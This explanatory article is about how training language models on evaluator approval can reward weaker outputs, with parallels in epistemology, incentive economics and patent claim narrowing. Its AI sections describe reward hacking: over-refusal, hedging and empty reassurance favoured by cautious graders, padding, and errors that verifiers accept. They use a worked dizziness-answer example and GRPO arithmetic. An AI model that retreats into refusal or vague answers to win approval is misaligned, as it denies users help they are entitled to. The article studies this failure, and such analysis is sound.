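# When optimizing for evaluator approval shrinks an output's usefulness

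## What does it mean to gain approval by saying less?

Many kinds of work have to pass a check. An examiner reads a patent application, a test suite runs against a new program, and the company behind a chatbot pays people, or prompts another model, to grade the chatbot's answers during training. These checks stand in for how useful the work is to the people it is for, which is harder to measure. Anyone who optimizes hard for passing the check will find that claiming less is one easy way to pass more often, because each claim gives the evaluator something to object to. The resulting work is less useful. Human authors do this too, but much of the recent research concerns language models, whose developers score very large numbers of outputs and make the high-scoring kinds more common.

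### One question, five answers

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, includes a question from a user who gets dizzy and cannot see after standing up too quickly, and who wants to know what is wrong. The full answer in the table below condenses the one OpenAI recommends. The other four answers are invented for comparison, as is the reviewer, a cautious person who looks for anything that might be wrong or cause trouble and takes off marks each time.

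| Answer | Wording | Cautious reviewer | Person who asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | The usual cause is orthostatic hypotension, a sudden drop in blood pressure on standing. Dehydration, some medications, and heart or nerve conditions can bring it on. Standing up slowly may prevent it. See a doctor if it is frequent or severe. | Has half a dozen statements to check, and may dislike the naming of a condition | Learns the likely cause, something to try, and when to worry |
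| Narrower | Standing up slowly may prevent the dizziness. | Finds one mild statement and passes it | Has something to try, but no idea of the cause |
| Hedged | This could possibly have something to do with blood pressure, though many things might play a part and it is hard to say. | Finds little to fault | Gets a faint pointer |
| Refusal | I can't give medical advice. Please see a doctor. | Passes it at once | Learns nothing about the dizziness |
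| Empty reassurance | It's good that you pay attention to your body. Lots of people have questions like this. | Finds nothing to fault | Learns nothing, and may conclude that all is well |

The full answer is the only one with much chance of failing, and it is the one the user would pick. An omission is also harder to notice than a refusal. A user who gets a refusal knows it and can ask elsewhere, but one who reads only the advice to stand up slowly has no way of knowing that a fuller answer would have mentioned medications.

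A reviewer applying OpenAI's standard would rank the answers differently and fail both the refusal and the empty reassurance in the table. When a user asks whether to buy a certain stock, OpenAI counts a reply that amounts to "I'm not a licensed adviser, and it depends on your goals" as a violation. The reply it recommends also declines to give direct advice, but it adds a general point about index funds and offers to look up analysts' reports.

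An *evaluator* is the person (such as a patent examiner), model or program that decides whether an output passes. *Approval* is the evaluator's favourable verdict or score. *Content* is how much an output commits to or supplies, such as the facts it states or the range of products a patent claim covers. *Usefulness* is what the output is worth to the person it is for, and approval ought to reflect it. A *retreat* is a change that raises the chance of approval by removing useful content.

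A longer answer can contain less content. The hedged answer in the table has more words than the narrower one but gives the user less to act on. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduces an early chat model's reply to a user who asked how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a running program. The four-paragraph reply warns against harming "any other living being" and never explains how to stop the process.

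A change is a retreat only if it both raises approval and removes useful content. Replacing the full answer with the refusal is a retreat under the cautious reviewer because it meets both conditions. Under a reviewer who fails needless refusals, the same change makes the answer worse without raising approval, so it isn't a retreat. A retreat also doesn't require intent. A patent lawyer may knowingly narrow a claim to get it past the examiner, but a training algorithm can produce the same kind of change without any plan.

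Retreat is one form of *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward without doing better at the intended task. Two other forms do the opposite, adding material that looks thorough to the evaluator but contributes nothing (padding) or claims that are persuasive but wrong (confident falsehood). Lambert gives long, confident-sounding answers as a typical product of over-optimization, and lists hedging and over-refusal (declining requests that the model could properly have answered) among its common signs in early chat models. So the same training method can make a model say more or less, depending on what its evaluator rewards.

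The remedies differ too. Fact-checking catches confident falsehoods, and a length penalty discourages padding, but neither prevents empty reassurance, which is short and contains no errors. Unless something balances them, both remedies encourage it.

### How developers train a model on approval

A language model starts out as a program that predicts text. To turn it into an assistant, developers have it write answers to many prompts, score those answers, and adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more probable. This process is called reinforcement learning, and the score is called the *reward*. The *policy* is the model being trained, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. At this stage, the policy learns about good and bad answers mostly through the reward, so what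 it learns depends heavily on who or what supplies that reward.

One source is people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a framework that *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) credits to Christiano and colleagues (2017), human evaluators compare outputs. People are inconsistent when they hand out numerical marks, so, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, developers show them two outputs at a time and ask which is better. People are also too slow and expensive to judge every answer in a training run. Developers therefore use the comparisons to train a second model, the *reward model*, which predicts what a person would choose. It gives each answer a score *r*, and the difference between two scores fixes the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

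$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. Lambert notes that adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, because only the gap between scores matters. Developers then train the policy to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with.

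According to Lambert, the most common practice when comparing answers is to record only which one won and discard how strongly the person preferred it. Suppose a reviewer picks a refusal over a full answer because of one doubtful phrase in the full answer. The training data will record a win for the refusal, just as it would if the entire full answer had been bad.

Developers can also skip the reward model and prompt an existing language model to act as the grader, or *judge*. An influential judging prompt, which Lambert reprints from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, tells the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and not to let length affect the verdict. Among these criteria, depth and level of detail favour answers with more content. A prompt that listed only accuracy would give the judge no stated reason to prefer the full answer about dizziness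 to the narrower one.

A *rubric* makes such instructions more specific. It is a list of criteria, often written for a single prompt, against which a judge or some other evaluator grades the answer. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the resulting reward as a weighted sum:

$$r(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer, *s* the score on criterion *c*ₖ, and *w*ₖ that criterion's weight. A rubric for the dizziness question might give 5 points for naming a drop in blood pressure as the usual cause, 3 for listing common triggers, 3 for advising the user to stand up slowly, and 4 for explaining when to see a doctor. It might also deduct 2 for stating a diagnosis as certain. The full answer would earn 15, the narrower one 3, and the empty reassurance 0. If the rubric kept only the deduction,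 the full answer and the empty reassurance would both score 0, the best possible mark.

For some tasks, a program can supply the reward by checking the final answer to a mathematics problem against a known solution, or by running the model's code against a set of tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the checking program a *verifier*. The reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. This is often more reliable than a human opinion, but Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, point out that code can pass the available tests and still fail on inputs that the tests leave out. They call responses that satisfy the verifier but fail the intended task *accepted errors*.

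Training on such a reward maximizes the share of responses that pass, whether or not they are correct. Suppose that out of 100 responses, 50 are correct and 10 are errors the verifier accepts, so 60 pass. If a later version of the policy gives 40 correct responses and 40 accepted errors, 80 pass, so its reward rises even though it does the job worse. Moya and colleagues prove that nobody can detect accepted errors from the training record alone, however complete it is, because the prompts, responses and rewards would look the same whether or not some passing responses were wrong. Detecting these errors requires information from a source other than the verifier.

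### From scores to habits

The remaining step is to turn scores into changes in the policy. A widely used method is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, the evaluator scores each of them, and the algorithm compares each score with the group's mean. Apart from a safeguard against dividing by zero, *OR Else* (2026) gives the *advantage* of answer *i* in a group of *G* as

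$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. An answer with a positive advantage scored above the group's mean, and the update makes it more probable. A negative advantage makes it less probable.

Suppose the five answers about dizziness form one group and the cautious reviewer scores the full answer 4 out of 10, the narrower and hedged answers 7 each, the refusal 9 and the empty reassurance 8. The mean is 7 and the standard deviation is about 1.67. The refusal gets an advantage of about +1.2, the reassurance +0.6, the narrower and hedged answers 0, and the full answer −1.8. After the update, the policy will refuse this question a little more often and answer it fully a little less often, although nobody instructed it to refuse. A reviewer who cared about the user might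 instead give 9, 6, 4, 1 and 0, in the table's order. The mean is then 4, the full answer has an advantage of about +1.5, and the same algorithm pushes the policy towards full answers.

Two features of the method matter for retreat. It compares each answer only with the others in its group, so a thin answer becomes more probable whenever the others score lower. It also applies the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer. The reviewer may have had no objection to the advice to stand up slowly, but this update makes that advice less probable along with the named condition that lowered the score.

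The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Its popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In training, approval is the measure and usefulness is what it is meant to measure. According to Lambert, the reward typically keeps climbing while the quality that developers care about improves for a time, peaks and then declines. The decline is easy to miss partly because the early improvement is real.

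### When less content is better

Saying less is sometimes exactly right, because the missing content may have been false, dangerous or unearned.

In one of OpenAI's examples, the better reply leaves out a falsehood. A user asks for the MD5 hash of the word "gremlin". An MD5 hash is a string of 32 characters that a computer calculates from a text, and nobody could guess it. In the recommended reply, the assistant says it is unsure and names a tool that can calculate the hash. A wrong hash counts as a violation even with "I believe" in front of it, and as a worse one without. The user loses nothing when the assistant leaves out the string, because a wrong hash is useless.

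Saying less most clearly deserves approval when a full answer would be dangerous. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a model should put safety limits ahead of a user's request for help making a bomb. The instructions might be accurate and very useful to the user, but they could harm other people, so an evaluator is right to approve only a refusal.

Unearned content is harder to spot because it may well be true. For the dizziness question, OpenAI lists a reply that contains only "You have orthostatic hypotension" as a violation. The diagnosis is probably correct, but nobody can know that from one sentence about standing up. The recommended answer describes only what is typically the case, which removes only commitment that the model had no grounds for. A patent examiner does much the same when making an applicant drop claims to things the applicant didn't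 invent.

OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes of a factual question in this order: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, a confident wrong answer. A hedge therefore moves a right answer down one place and a wrong answer up one. The company's rule of thumb is to express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, change what the user does. This is an aim, and OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that its models did not yet fully meet it. The ranking is also hard to apply, because an evaluator who does not know whether the unhedged answer was right cannot tell whether the hedge weakened a right answer or made a wrong one less confident. Evaluators face the same problem with every refusal and every narrowed claim.

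## Why does rewarding approval alone favour weaker outputs?

An evaluator who doesn't know whether a statement is true can still judge how likely it is to be true. This favours weaker statements. If statement A *entails* statement B, meaning that B must be true whenever A is, then B is at least as probable as A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives an example about the novelist George Eliot. If she wrote more than six novels, she also wrote more than five, so it would be irrational to be more confident in "more than six" than in "more than five".

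When one statement implies another, the stronger one can't be more likely to be true. A reviewer who approves whatever seems most likely to be true therefore never has a reason to prefer the stronger statement. At best the two tie, when the reviewer is equally sure of both.

The rule applies to whole answers too, because an answer is entirely correct only if every statement in it is. Suppose a full answer about dizziness contains six statements, the reviewer is 95% sure of each, and errors are independent. The chance that all six are correct is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. Cutting the answer to three statements raises that chance to about 86%, cutting it to one raises it to 95%, and an answer with no claims cannot be wrong. Each cut improves the odds of approval, even though the removed statement was very probably true.

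An author who fears rejection can replace any uncertain statement with a weaker one that follows from it, without learning anything new about the subject. This works even though entailment doesn't rank every pair of statements. For example, neither "dehydration caused this" nor "a medication caused this" follows from the other, so entailment gives no reason to approve one before the other.

### Why truth can't be the only goal

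In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a statement has more content when more possible observations would refute it. A forecast of rain in Leeds tomorrow afternoon can fail in more ways than a forecast of rain somewhere in England within the next week, so it has more content and is less probable. A tautology such as "it will rain or it won't" is certain to be true but has no content, because it rules nothing out.

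Popper compares four possible laws of astronomy. The strongest is that all heavenly bodies in closed orbits move in circles. An author could weaken it by limiting it to planets, or by replacing "circles" with "ellipses", since a circle is a special kind of ellipse. Both changes together give the weakest law, that all planets move in ellipses. Limiting the law to planets resembles narrowing a patent claim, while changing to ellipses resembles hedging, because the law then covers the same objects less precisely. Both changes make the law safer, but Popper advised scientists to prefer the theories they can test most severely, which are the ones with the most content.

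The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* considers an inquirer who cares only about truth. If every true answer is worth 1 and every false answer is worth 0, an answer's expected value equals its probability. The best answers are then those that are already certain, including tautologies. "I don't know" counts as a tautology because it leaves every possibility open. By this standard, anyone who is unsure of an answer makes progress by swapping it for a weaker one.

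Caring only about content is no better. If an answer's value is 1 minus its prior probability, the best answer is a contradiction, which has a probability of zero. Isaac Levi, an American philosopher, proposed a compromise in *Gambling with Truth* (1967). The expected value of accepting an answer *g*, given evidence *e*, is

$$a\,I(g) + (1 - a)\,P(g \mid e)$$

*P* is the probability that the answer is true. *I* is the answer's content, which Levi measures by how many of the possible complete answers it rules out, on a scale from 0 for a tautology to 1 for a complete answer. The weight *a*, between 0 and ½, represents boldness, or how much risk of error the inquirer will accept for a more informative answer.

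In an example from Olsson's *Potential Answers* (2006), a chemist wants to predict whether a liquid will turn red, white or blue, and thinks red has a 90% chance, white 9% and blue 1%. Olsson uses a version of Levi's rule in which an answer's score is its probability minus the boldness, *q*, times the share of the three colours it leaves open. The table gives the scores of three possible answers, with the highest in each column in bold.

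| Answer | *q* = 0 | *q* = 0.2 | *q* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.90 | 0.83 | **0.80** |
| Red or white | 0.99 | **0.86** | 0.79 |
| Red, white or blue | **1.00** | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The evidence is the same in every column, but the best answer changes with boldness, *q*. At *q* = 0.3 the chemist should predict red, at 0.2 "red or white", and at 0 only what everyone knew before asking. Olsson describes an inquirer with no boldness as a sceptic who always declines to go beyond current beliefs. If a reviewer approves work only for being probably true, the author's best answer is likewise one that adds nothing to what is already known.

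Under Levi's rule, every false answer ranks below every true one, so a slightly wrong estimate is worse than a tautology. The encyclopedia lists this among the rule's problems. People don't judge estimates this way. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), Yaniv and Foster asked participants to rank estimates of uncertain quantities. One question was how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. After learning that the answer was 159, participants chose between "140–150" and "50–300". *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) reports that 90% preferred the narrower range, although only the wider one contains 159.

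They explain the choice as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. They measure inaccuracy as the distance from the middle of the range to the truth, divided by the width of the range. The narrow estimate scores 14/10, or 1.4, and the wide one 16/250, or about 0.06. The wide range is far more accurate by this measure, but people still reject it because it is so uninformative.

People also make this trade when they answer questions. Someone who is unsure of a memory can withhold it or give a coarse version that is unlikely to be wrong, such as a decade instead of a year. Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002) found that people adjust how coarse their answers are to balance accuracy against informativeness. People bring some willingness of their own to risk a more precise answer, whereas training that adjusts a model only to raise its reward includes no such separate push toward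 informativeness.

### A model with one number

A simple model helps show how much usefulness is lost when an author weakens an output to win approval. The author chooses the output's strength, *c*, from 0 (empty) to 1 (the strongest possible). The evaluator approves the output with probability 1 − *c*. An approved output is worth *c* to the user, and a rejected one is worth nothing.

An author who wants only approval chooses strength *c* = 0, which is certain to pass but worthless. An author who wants to be useful maximizes the expected value, *c*(1 − *c*). This peaks at *c* = ½, where its slope, 1 − 2*c*, is zero. The best output is therefore of middling strength, and the evaluator rejects it half the time. If the evaluator never rejected this author's work, that would be a sign that the author was claiming too little.

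Rejections can also have a cost of their own, such as a delay or a legal fee. If each one costs *L*, the expected value becomes *c*(1 − *c*) − *Lc*, because the evaluator rejects with probability *c*. The slope is now 1 − 2*c* − *L*, so the best strength is

$$c^* = \frac{1 - L}{2}$$

As the penalty for rejection, *L*, rises, the best output gets weaker. At *L* = 1, where the penalty equals the most the strongest output could be worth, the best output is empty.

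| Strength *c* | Chance of approval | Expected value, *L* = 0 | Expected value, *L* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 0.19 | **0.06** |
| 0.5 | 50% | **0.25** | 0 |
| 0.75 | 25% | 0.19 | −0.19 |
| 1 | 0% | 0 | −0.50 |

Whether this caution is proper depends on whom a rejection harms. If a rejected output does real harm worth 0.2, the best strength is 0.4, and the author's restraint leaves everyone better off. But if the author personally loses 0.8 from each rejection because a manager counts them, the author will choose 0.1. Counting only the real harm, this extra caution lowers the expected value from 0.16 to 0.07.

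A bonus for approval has the same effect as a fine for rejection. If the author receives the output's value plus a fixed bonus *s* whenever it passes, the total is *c*(1 − *c*) + *s*(1 − *c*), which is highest when the strength *c* is (1 − *s*)/2. The author therefore does best with an empty output once the bonus is as large as the value of the strongest output, even though the author still benefits from the output's value.

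A lenient evaluator doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the strongest output passes 90% of the time, so the chance of approval is 1 − *c*/10. An author who wants to be useful would choose the strongest output, with an expected value of 0.9. An author who wants only approval would still choose the empty one, giving up all that value to gain ten percentage points of approval. This loss is more than three times the 0.25 lost with the stricter evaluator.

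The straight line in the model is a simplification, and real approval rates will curve, but the main result holds as long as stronger outputs pass less often. That result describes where optimization leads if nothing stops it. In practice, the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model can stop the shift towards weaker outputs partway. The stopping point then depends on the starting model's behaviour and the size of the penalty, neither of which measures what users need.

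### Effort moves to whatever earns the reward

Economists know a similar problem from the workplace, where extra pay makes people work harder but also changes which parts of the job they work on. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) opens with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in order to drill the basic skills on the test.

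Holmstrom and Milgrom's clearest case is a contractor renovating a house. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done with no care at all is worth nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the contractor will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and doesn't mind how that work is divided between speed and care. For a fixed fee, the contractor is therefore willing to divide it as the homeowner asks. If the homeowner adds a bonus for speed, only the hours spent on speed earn extra money, so the contractor spends every hour on speed and the job becomes worthless. Paying less for faster work also fails, because the contractor then ignores the deadline. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that, among contracts that pay a fixed sum plus a fixed rate for measured performance, the best one here sets the rate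 at zero.

The same argument applies to outputs under review, with approval in place of speed and useful content in place of care. It depends on the two kinds of effort competing. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that a stronger reward for the measured task becomes more attractive when work on one task makes the other easier. For example, correcting a mistake in an answer raises both its approval and its usefulness, which may partly explain why quality improves early in training before it declines. The conflict begins when the easy corrections run out and the simplest way to avoid another objection is to delete the claim.

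The economists' remedy of fixed pay doesn't work so well for training models. A contractor on a fixed fee still works, but a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a constant reward, because every advantage is then zero. A constant reward therefore removes the pressure towards weaker outputs, but it also prevents the model from learning what the developer hoped to teach.

### Reviewers who answer only for bad approvals

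Reviewers have incentives of their own. A reviewer who approves something harmful may have to explain the decision after a customer complains or a newspaper prints it. When a reviewer rejects something useful, the person who would have benefited rarely finds out. The employer can therefore see how well reviewers keep bad work out, but not how well they let good work through. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument suggests that reviewers will put their effort into keeping bad work out.

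A reviewer who shares more in the losses from bad approvals than in the gains from good ones can set too strict a standard. Suppose approving a good output gains 1, approving a bad one loses 4, and rejecting either has no effect. If *p* is the chance that an output is bad, approval is worthwhile when 1 − *p* > 4*p*, or *p* < 20%. A reviewer who bears the full loss from a bad approval but gets only a tenth of the credit for a good one will approve only when 0.1(1 − *p*) > 4*p*, which requires *p* to be below about 2.4%. That reviewer would reject an output with a 10% chance of being bad, even though approving it would be worthwhile.

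A reviewer who gets no credit for good approvals gains nothing by approving work and risks blame whenever there is doubt about it. Few workplaces would tolerate a reviewer who rejected everything, but one who has to approve something can pick the blandest work available. Authors who want to pass will learn to produce bland work. The effect can also outlast the reviewer, because a reward model trained on these verdicts will give bland answers high scores for as long as developers use it.

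Large potential losses do justify high standards. If a bad output in this example caused a loss of 40 instead of 4, approval would be worthwhile only when the chance of a bad output was below 2.4%, and the one-sided reviewer's original threshold would be about right. Under asymmetric blame, unlike proper caution, the reviewer applies a standard suited to a much more dangerous product.

### When the argument fails

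Many evaluators are more likely to pass a stronger output, contrary to what this section has assumed so far. Most of Yaniv and Foster's participants preferred a precise estimate that they knew to be wrong. In the 16 studies of *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, laypeople often cared more about getting near-perfect predictions than about the size of the errors when predictions missed. An author who wants such people's approval therefore has reason to give an exact figure and risk being wrong. Tests that score both blanks and wrong answers as zero encourage guessing in a similar way.

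Rewarding approval alone can lead to large overclaims. Yaniv and Foster asked 43 people for ranges that they were 95% sure contained the right answers to general-knowledge questions, such as the height of Mount Everest. Only 43% of the ranges did. The median participant would have needed ranges 17 times as wide to reach 95%. Participants could in principle have reached the target by giving enormous ranges, so asking for accuracy was not enough to make them retreat to vague answers.

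Yaniv and Foster suggest that timing plays a part, because a listener can tell at once whether a forecast is informative but may have to wait months to find out whether it was accurate. Forecasters are therefore rewarded for detail first. What a grader is able to judge roughly predicts which error a review process will encourage. Authors will be encouraged to claim too much if the grader notices detail and a confident tone but cannot check the facts, and too little if the grader can find mistakes but doesn't know what a complete answer would contain.

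Requiring a minimum amount of content also changes the outcome. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) studied people who could choose how precise their answers should be. People who know enough can find an answer that is both informative and likely to be right, but these aims conflict when they know too little. The study found that people often gave informative answers they were less confident in, particularly when they knew little. The results also suggest that people use "don't know", where it is available, to avoid the conflict. A minimum that applies to answers but exempts refusals still allows this.

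In the model, a minimum of 0.3 leads an approval-seeking author to choose exactly 0.3, because anything stronger only lowers the odds of approval. A minimum of 0.5 would produce the most useful output, but to set it, an evaluator would need to know how to measure content and how much the author could reasonably supply. If nobody can answer a question, a strict minimum forces people to guess.

Authors who deal with the same people again have another reason to be useful. A consultant whose reports always pass review but never help anyone may lose the client. Suppose future business is worth *F* times the value of the current output, on a scale where a single approval is worth 1. The author then maximizes (1 − *c*) + *Fc*(1 − *c*). When *F* is greater than 1, the best strength is (1 − 1/*F*)/2, which is 0.25 for *F* = 2 and 0.4 for *F* = 5. When *F* is 1 or less, the author still submits an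 empty output, because the business gained from a stronger one wouldn't make up for the lower chance of approval.

This protection works only if clients notice that the work is useless and can act on it. Even a user who notices and switches to another chatbot doesn't affect a training run that scores each answer separately, unless the developer learns why the user left and changes the reward.

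## What happens to patent claims when the aim is to get them allowed?

Patent applicants need an examiner's approval, but they also want broad claims. A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling whatever its claims cover, so a broad claim is worth more than a narrow one. Examiners are also more likely to reject it. Applicants therefore tend to claim too much at first, then narrow their claims after each rejection until the examiner allows them. Some of this narrowing removes coverage they were never entitled to, but if they narrow the claims more than the law requires, they lose protection the invention had earned.

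### How a claim works

A patent claim is a single sentence that lists the conditions a product or method must meet to fall under it. Each condition is a *limitation*, and the range of things that meet all of them is the *claim scope*. A product must meet every limitation to infringe a claim literally, so a competitor can avoid literal infringement by leaving out just one. Adding parts usually doesn't help, because most claims use the word "comprising", which allows for extras.

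Examiners apply nearly the same test to earlier documents. A document *anticipates* a claim, and so blocks it, if that document alone discloses every limitation of the claim. In *Peters v. Active* (1889), the US Supreme Court wrote, "That which infringes, if later, would anticipate, if earlier."

Adding a limitation therefore makes a claim easier to allow, because fewer earlier documents contain everything the claim lists, but also easier to design around, because fewer future products do. An examiner can also reject a claim as obvious by combining several earlier documents. An extra limitation often helps against that objection too, but less reliably, because the examiner may find the added feature in one more document.

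Most applications contain several claims. An *independent* claim stands alone. A *dependent* claim refers to another claim and adds at least one limitation, as in "The lamp of claim 1, wherein the battery is rechargeable." It cannot be broader than the claim it refers to, and applicants use it as a fallback.

### One claim, two amendments

Suppose an inventor builds a rear bicycle lamp that senses from its own motion when the bicycle is braking, and then shines more brightly. The application claims:

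> A rear bicycle lamp comprising a light source, a battery, a sensor, and a controller that changes the brightness of the light source in response to the sensor.

The examiner finds an earlier document about a lamp that dims in daylight. The lamp has a light source, a battery, a light sensor and a controller, so the document anticipates the claim. The applicant adds "wherein the controller brightens the light source when the sensor detects braking". The inventor loses nothing they were entitled to, because somebody else had already thought of dimming a lamp in daylight.

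The examiner then finds a document describing a lamp that brightens when the rider presses a switch on the brake lever. The switch is a sensor that detects braking, so the document anticipates the amended claim. The applicant could now require only that the sensor be an accelerometer, a device that measures changes in speed. But the inventor's lamp contains a three-axis accelerometer, so to be safe the applicant writes "wherein the sensor is a three-axis accelerometer". The examiner allows the claim.

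The table shows which lamps each version covers, including a later lamp from a rival who uses a simpler, single-axis accelerometer.

| Lamp | Claim as filed | With "detects braking" | Also with "accelerometer" | Also with "three-axis accelerometer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier lamp that dims in daylight | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Earlier lamp with a brake-lever switch | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
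| Inventor's lamp | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Rival's lamp | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

Either "accelerometer" or "three-axis accelerometer" is enough to distinguish the claim from the two earlier documents. Adding "three-axis" would help only if the examiner went on to find an earlier lamp with a simpler accelerometer. It guards against one more rejection, but the inventor loses the right to stop the rival.

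Examiners reject claims for covering too much, not too little, so they would allow a claim even if it were narrower than it needed to be. An applicant therefore can't learn from an allowance how much broader the claim could have been.

Applicants have reason to accept this because each further round brings legal fees and delay. These act like the cost of rejection in the previous section's model and favour a weaker claim. An applicant who expects competitors to copy the lamp closely may also think the extra scope isn't worth another argument.

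### How amendments can bind the owner later

An amendment can narrow a patent's protection more than its wording suggests. Under the *doctrine of equivalents*, US courts sometimes find infringement when a product doesn't literally meet a claim limitation but has something equivalent in its place. This stops copiers from avoiding infringement through trivial substitutions. *Prosecution history estoppel* restricts the doctrine, so an owner who narrowed a claim to get a patent generally can't use equivalents to recover what the amendment gave up.

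The leading case is the US Supreme Court's 2002 decision in *Festo v. Shoketsu*. Festo owned patents on a device that uses magnets to move objects along a cylinder. It had amended its claims to require a pair of sealing rings and, in one patent, an outer sleeve made of magnetizable material. A competitor then sold a device with a single two-way sealing ring and a sleeve that couldn't be magnetized. The appeals court had ruled that when a patent owner narrows part of a claim by amendment, that part no longer covers any equivalents.

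The Supreme Court rejected that absolute rule but kept a strong presumption that an owner who narrowed a claim to meet a requirement of patent law surrendered everything between the original and new wording. The owner can rebut the presumption by showing that nobody could have foreseen the equivalent at the time of the amendment, that the reason for the amendment was at most tangentially related to the equivalent, or that for some other reason the owner couldn't reasonably have been expected to describe it. Festo still lost its case in 2007, when the appeals court upheld a finding that the competitor's sleeve had been foreseeable.

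The bicycle lamp's owner would have the same problem. The amendment replaced any sensor that detects braking with a three-axis accelerometer, so a court would presume that the owner had surrendered single-axis accelerometers. Engineers already knew about those, so the owner could hardly call them unforeseeable. If the original application had said "three-axis accelerometer" from the start, the owner could at least have argued that the rival's sensor was equivalent. By amending the claim cautiously, the owner lost the literal claim to the rival's lamp and probably the equivalence argument too.

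### Claims get longer on the way to a patent

Marco, Sarnoff and deGrazia (2016), in *Patent Claims and Patent Scope*, carried out the first large study of how claims change during examination in the United States. Their two simple measures of scope were the number of words in a document's shortest independent claim and the number of independent claims. A longer claim usually contains more limitations and is therefore narrower. More independent claims should mean a broader patent, because each should cover something the others don't.

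In one example, the examiner allowed an application for a method of supplying data through digital certificates after the applicant moved most of the text of two dependent claims into claim 1. Patent lawyers call this "rolling up" the dependent claims, and it always makes the independent claim longer and narrower.

The dataset contains about 4 million applications published from 2001 to 2014 and 4.9 million patents granted from 1976 to 2014. For 2.1 million patents, Marco and colleagues could compare the published application with the final patent.

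| Documents | Number | Mean words in shortest independent claim | Median words | Mean number of independent claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications later abandoned, at publication | 1.09 million | 94.2 | 75 | 3.03 |
| Applications later granted, at publication | 2.11 million | 111.4 | 90 | 3.08 |
| The same applications, at grant | 2.11 million | 155.9 | 136 | 2.70 |

Marco and colleagues report an overall rise from 106 words at publication to 156 at grant. The 106-word figure includes applications that never became patents, so the comparison slightly overstates the growth. In the matched pairs, the shortest independent claim grew 40%, from 111 words to 156. About a quarter of the pairs showed no change in length, so the rest grew by about 60 words on average.

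Applications that became patents also started with longer claims than those that applicants later abandoned. The gap averaged 17 words and appeared in all eight of the Patent Office's technology groups. This fits the idea that narrow claims are easier to get allowed, but it doesn't show that the abandoned applications would have succeeded with longer claims. Their inventions may have been less original, or the applicants may have lost interest. The data also don't include the wording of claims when they were abandoned, so they can't rule out that some applicants narrowed their claims several times before giving up.

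The length of the shortest claim and the number of independent claims capture different kinds of narrowing. In computer networking, the shortest claim grew by 76 words while the number of independent claims barely fell. In biotechnology and organic chemistry, the shortest claim grew by only 11 words, but the average patent lost 1.5 of its 3.75 independent claims. Judging by claim length alone, biotechnology applicants would seem to give up very little.

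Marco and colleagues checked whether the measures reflect scope by comparing them with four features that earlier researchers had linked to broad patents: citations from later patents, the number of technology classes a patent belongs to, whether its owner paid fees to keep it in force for the full term, and whether it was among the first in a new class. Patents with more independent claims scored higher on all four. Patents with longer claims belonged to fewer classes, were less likely to be kept in force for the full term, and received fewer citations, though the relationship with citations reversed once the researchers accounted for the number of independent claims. Claim length had no clear relationship with being early in a new class.

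The fee payments are the best sign here of what a patent is worth to its owner, who must decide three times whether it justifies the next fee. They suggest that narrower patents are worth less. However, the analysis explained only about 2% of the variation in who kept paying, so many other factors matter more than claim length.

A word count also can't show whether a claim was narrowed for good reason or gave up more than it had to. The average patent's 45 extra words could be like "when the sensor detects braking", which kept the inventor from claiming someone else's idea, or like "three-axis", which gave away part of the inventor's own idea.

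### How much of the lost ground was padding?

Many patent claims are too broad when they reach the examiner. In *Screening Property Rights for Innovation*, Matcham and Schankerman (2023) built an economic model in which applicants "pad" their applications by claiming more than their inventions justify. In the model, padding that survives examination brings a broader patent, but more padding also makes the negotiation longer and more expensive. The examiner estimates, with some error, how much scope the invention deserves. The Patent Office's incentives favour finishing quickly, but the examiner's sense of duty makes it unpleasant to grant too much.

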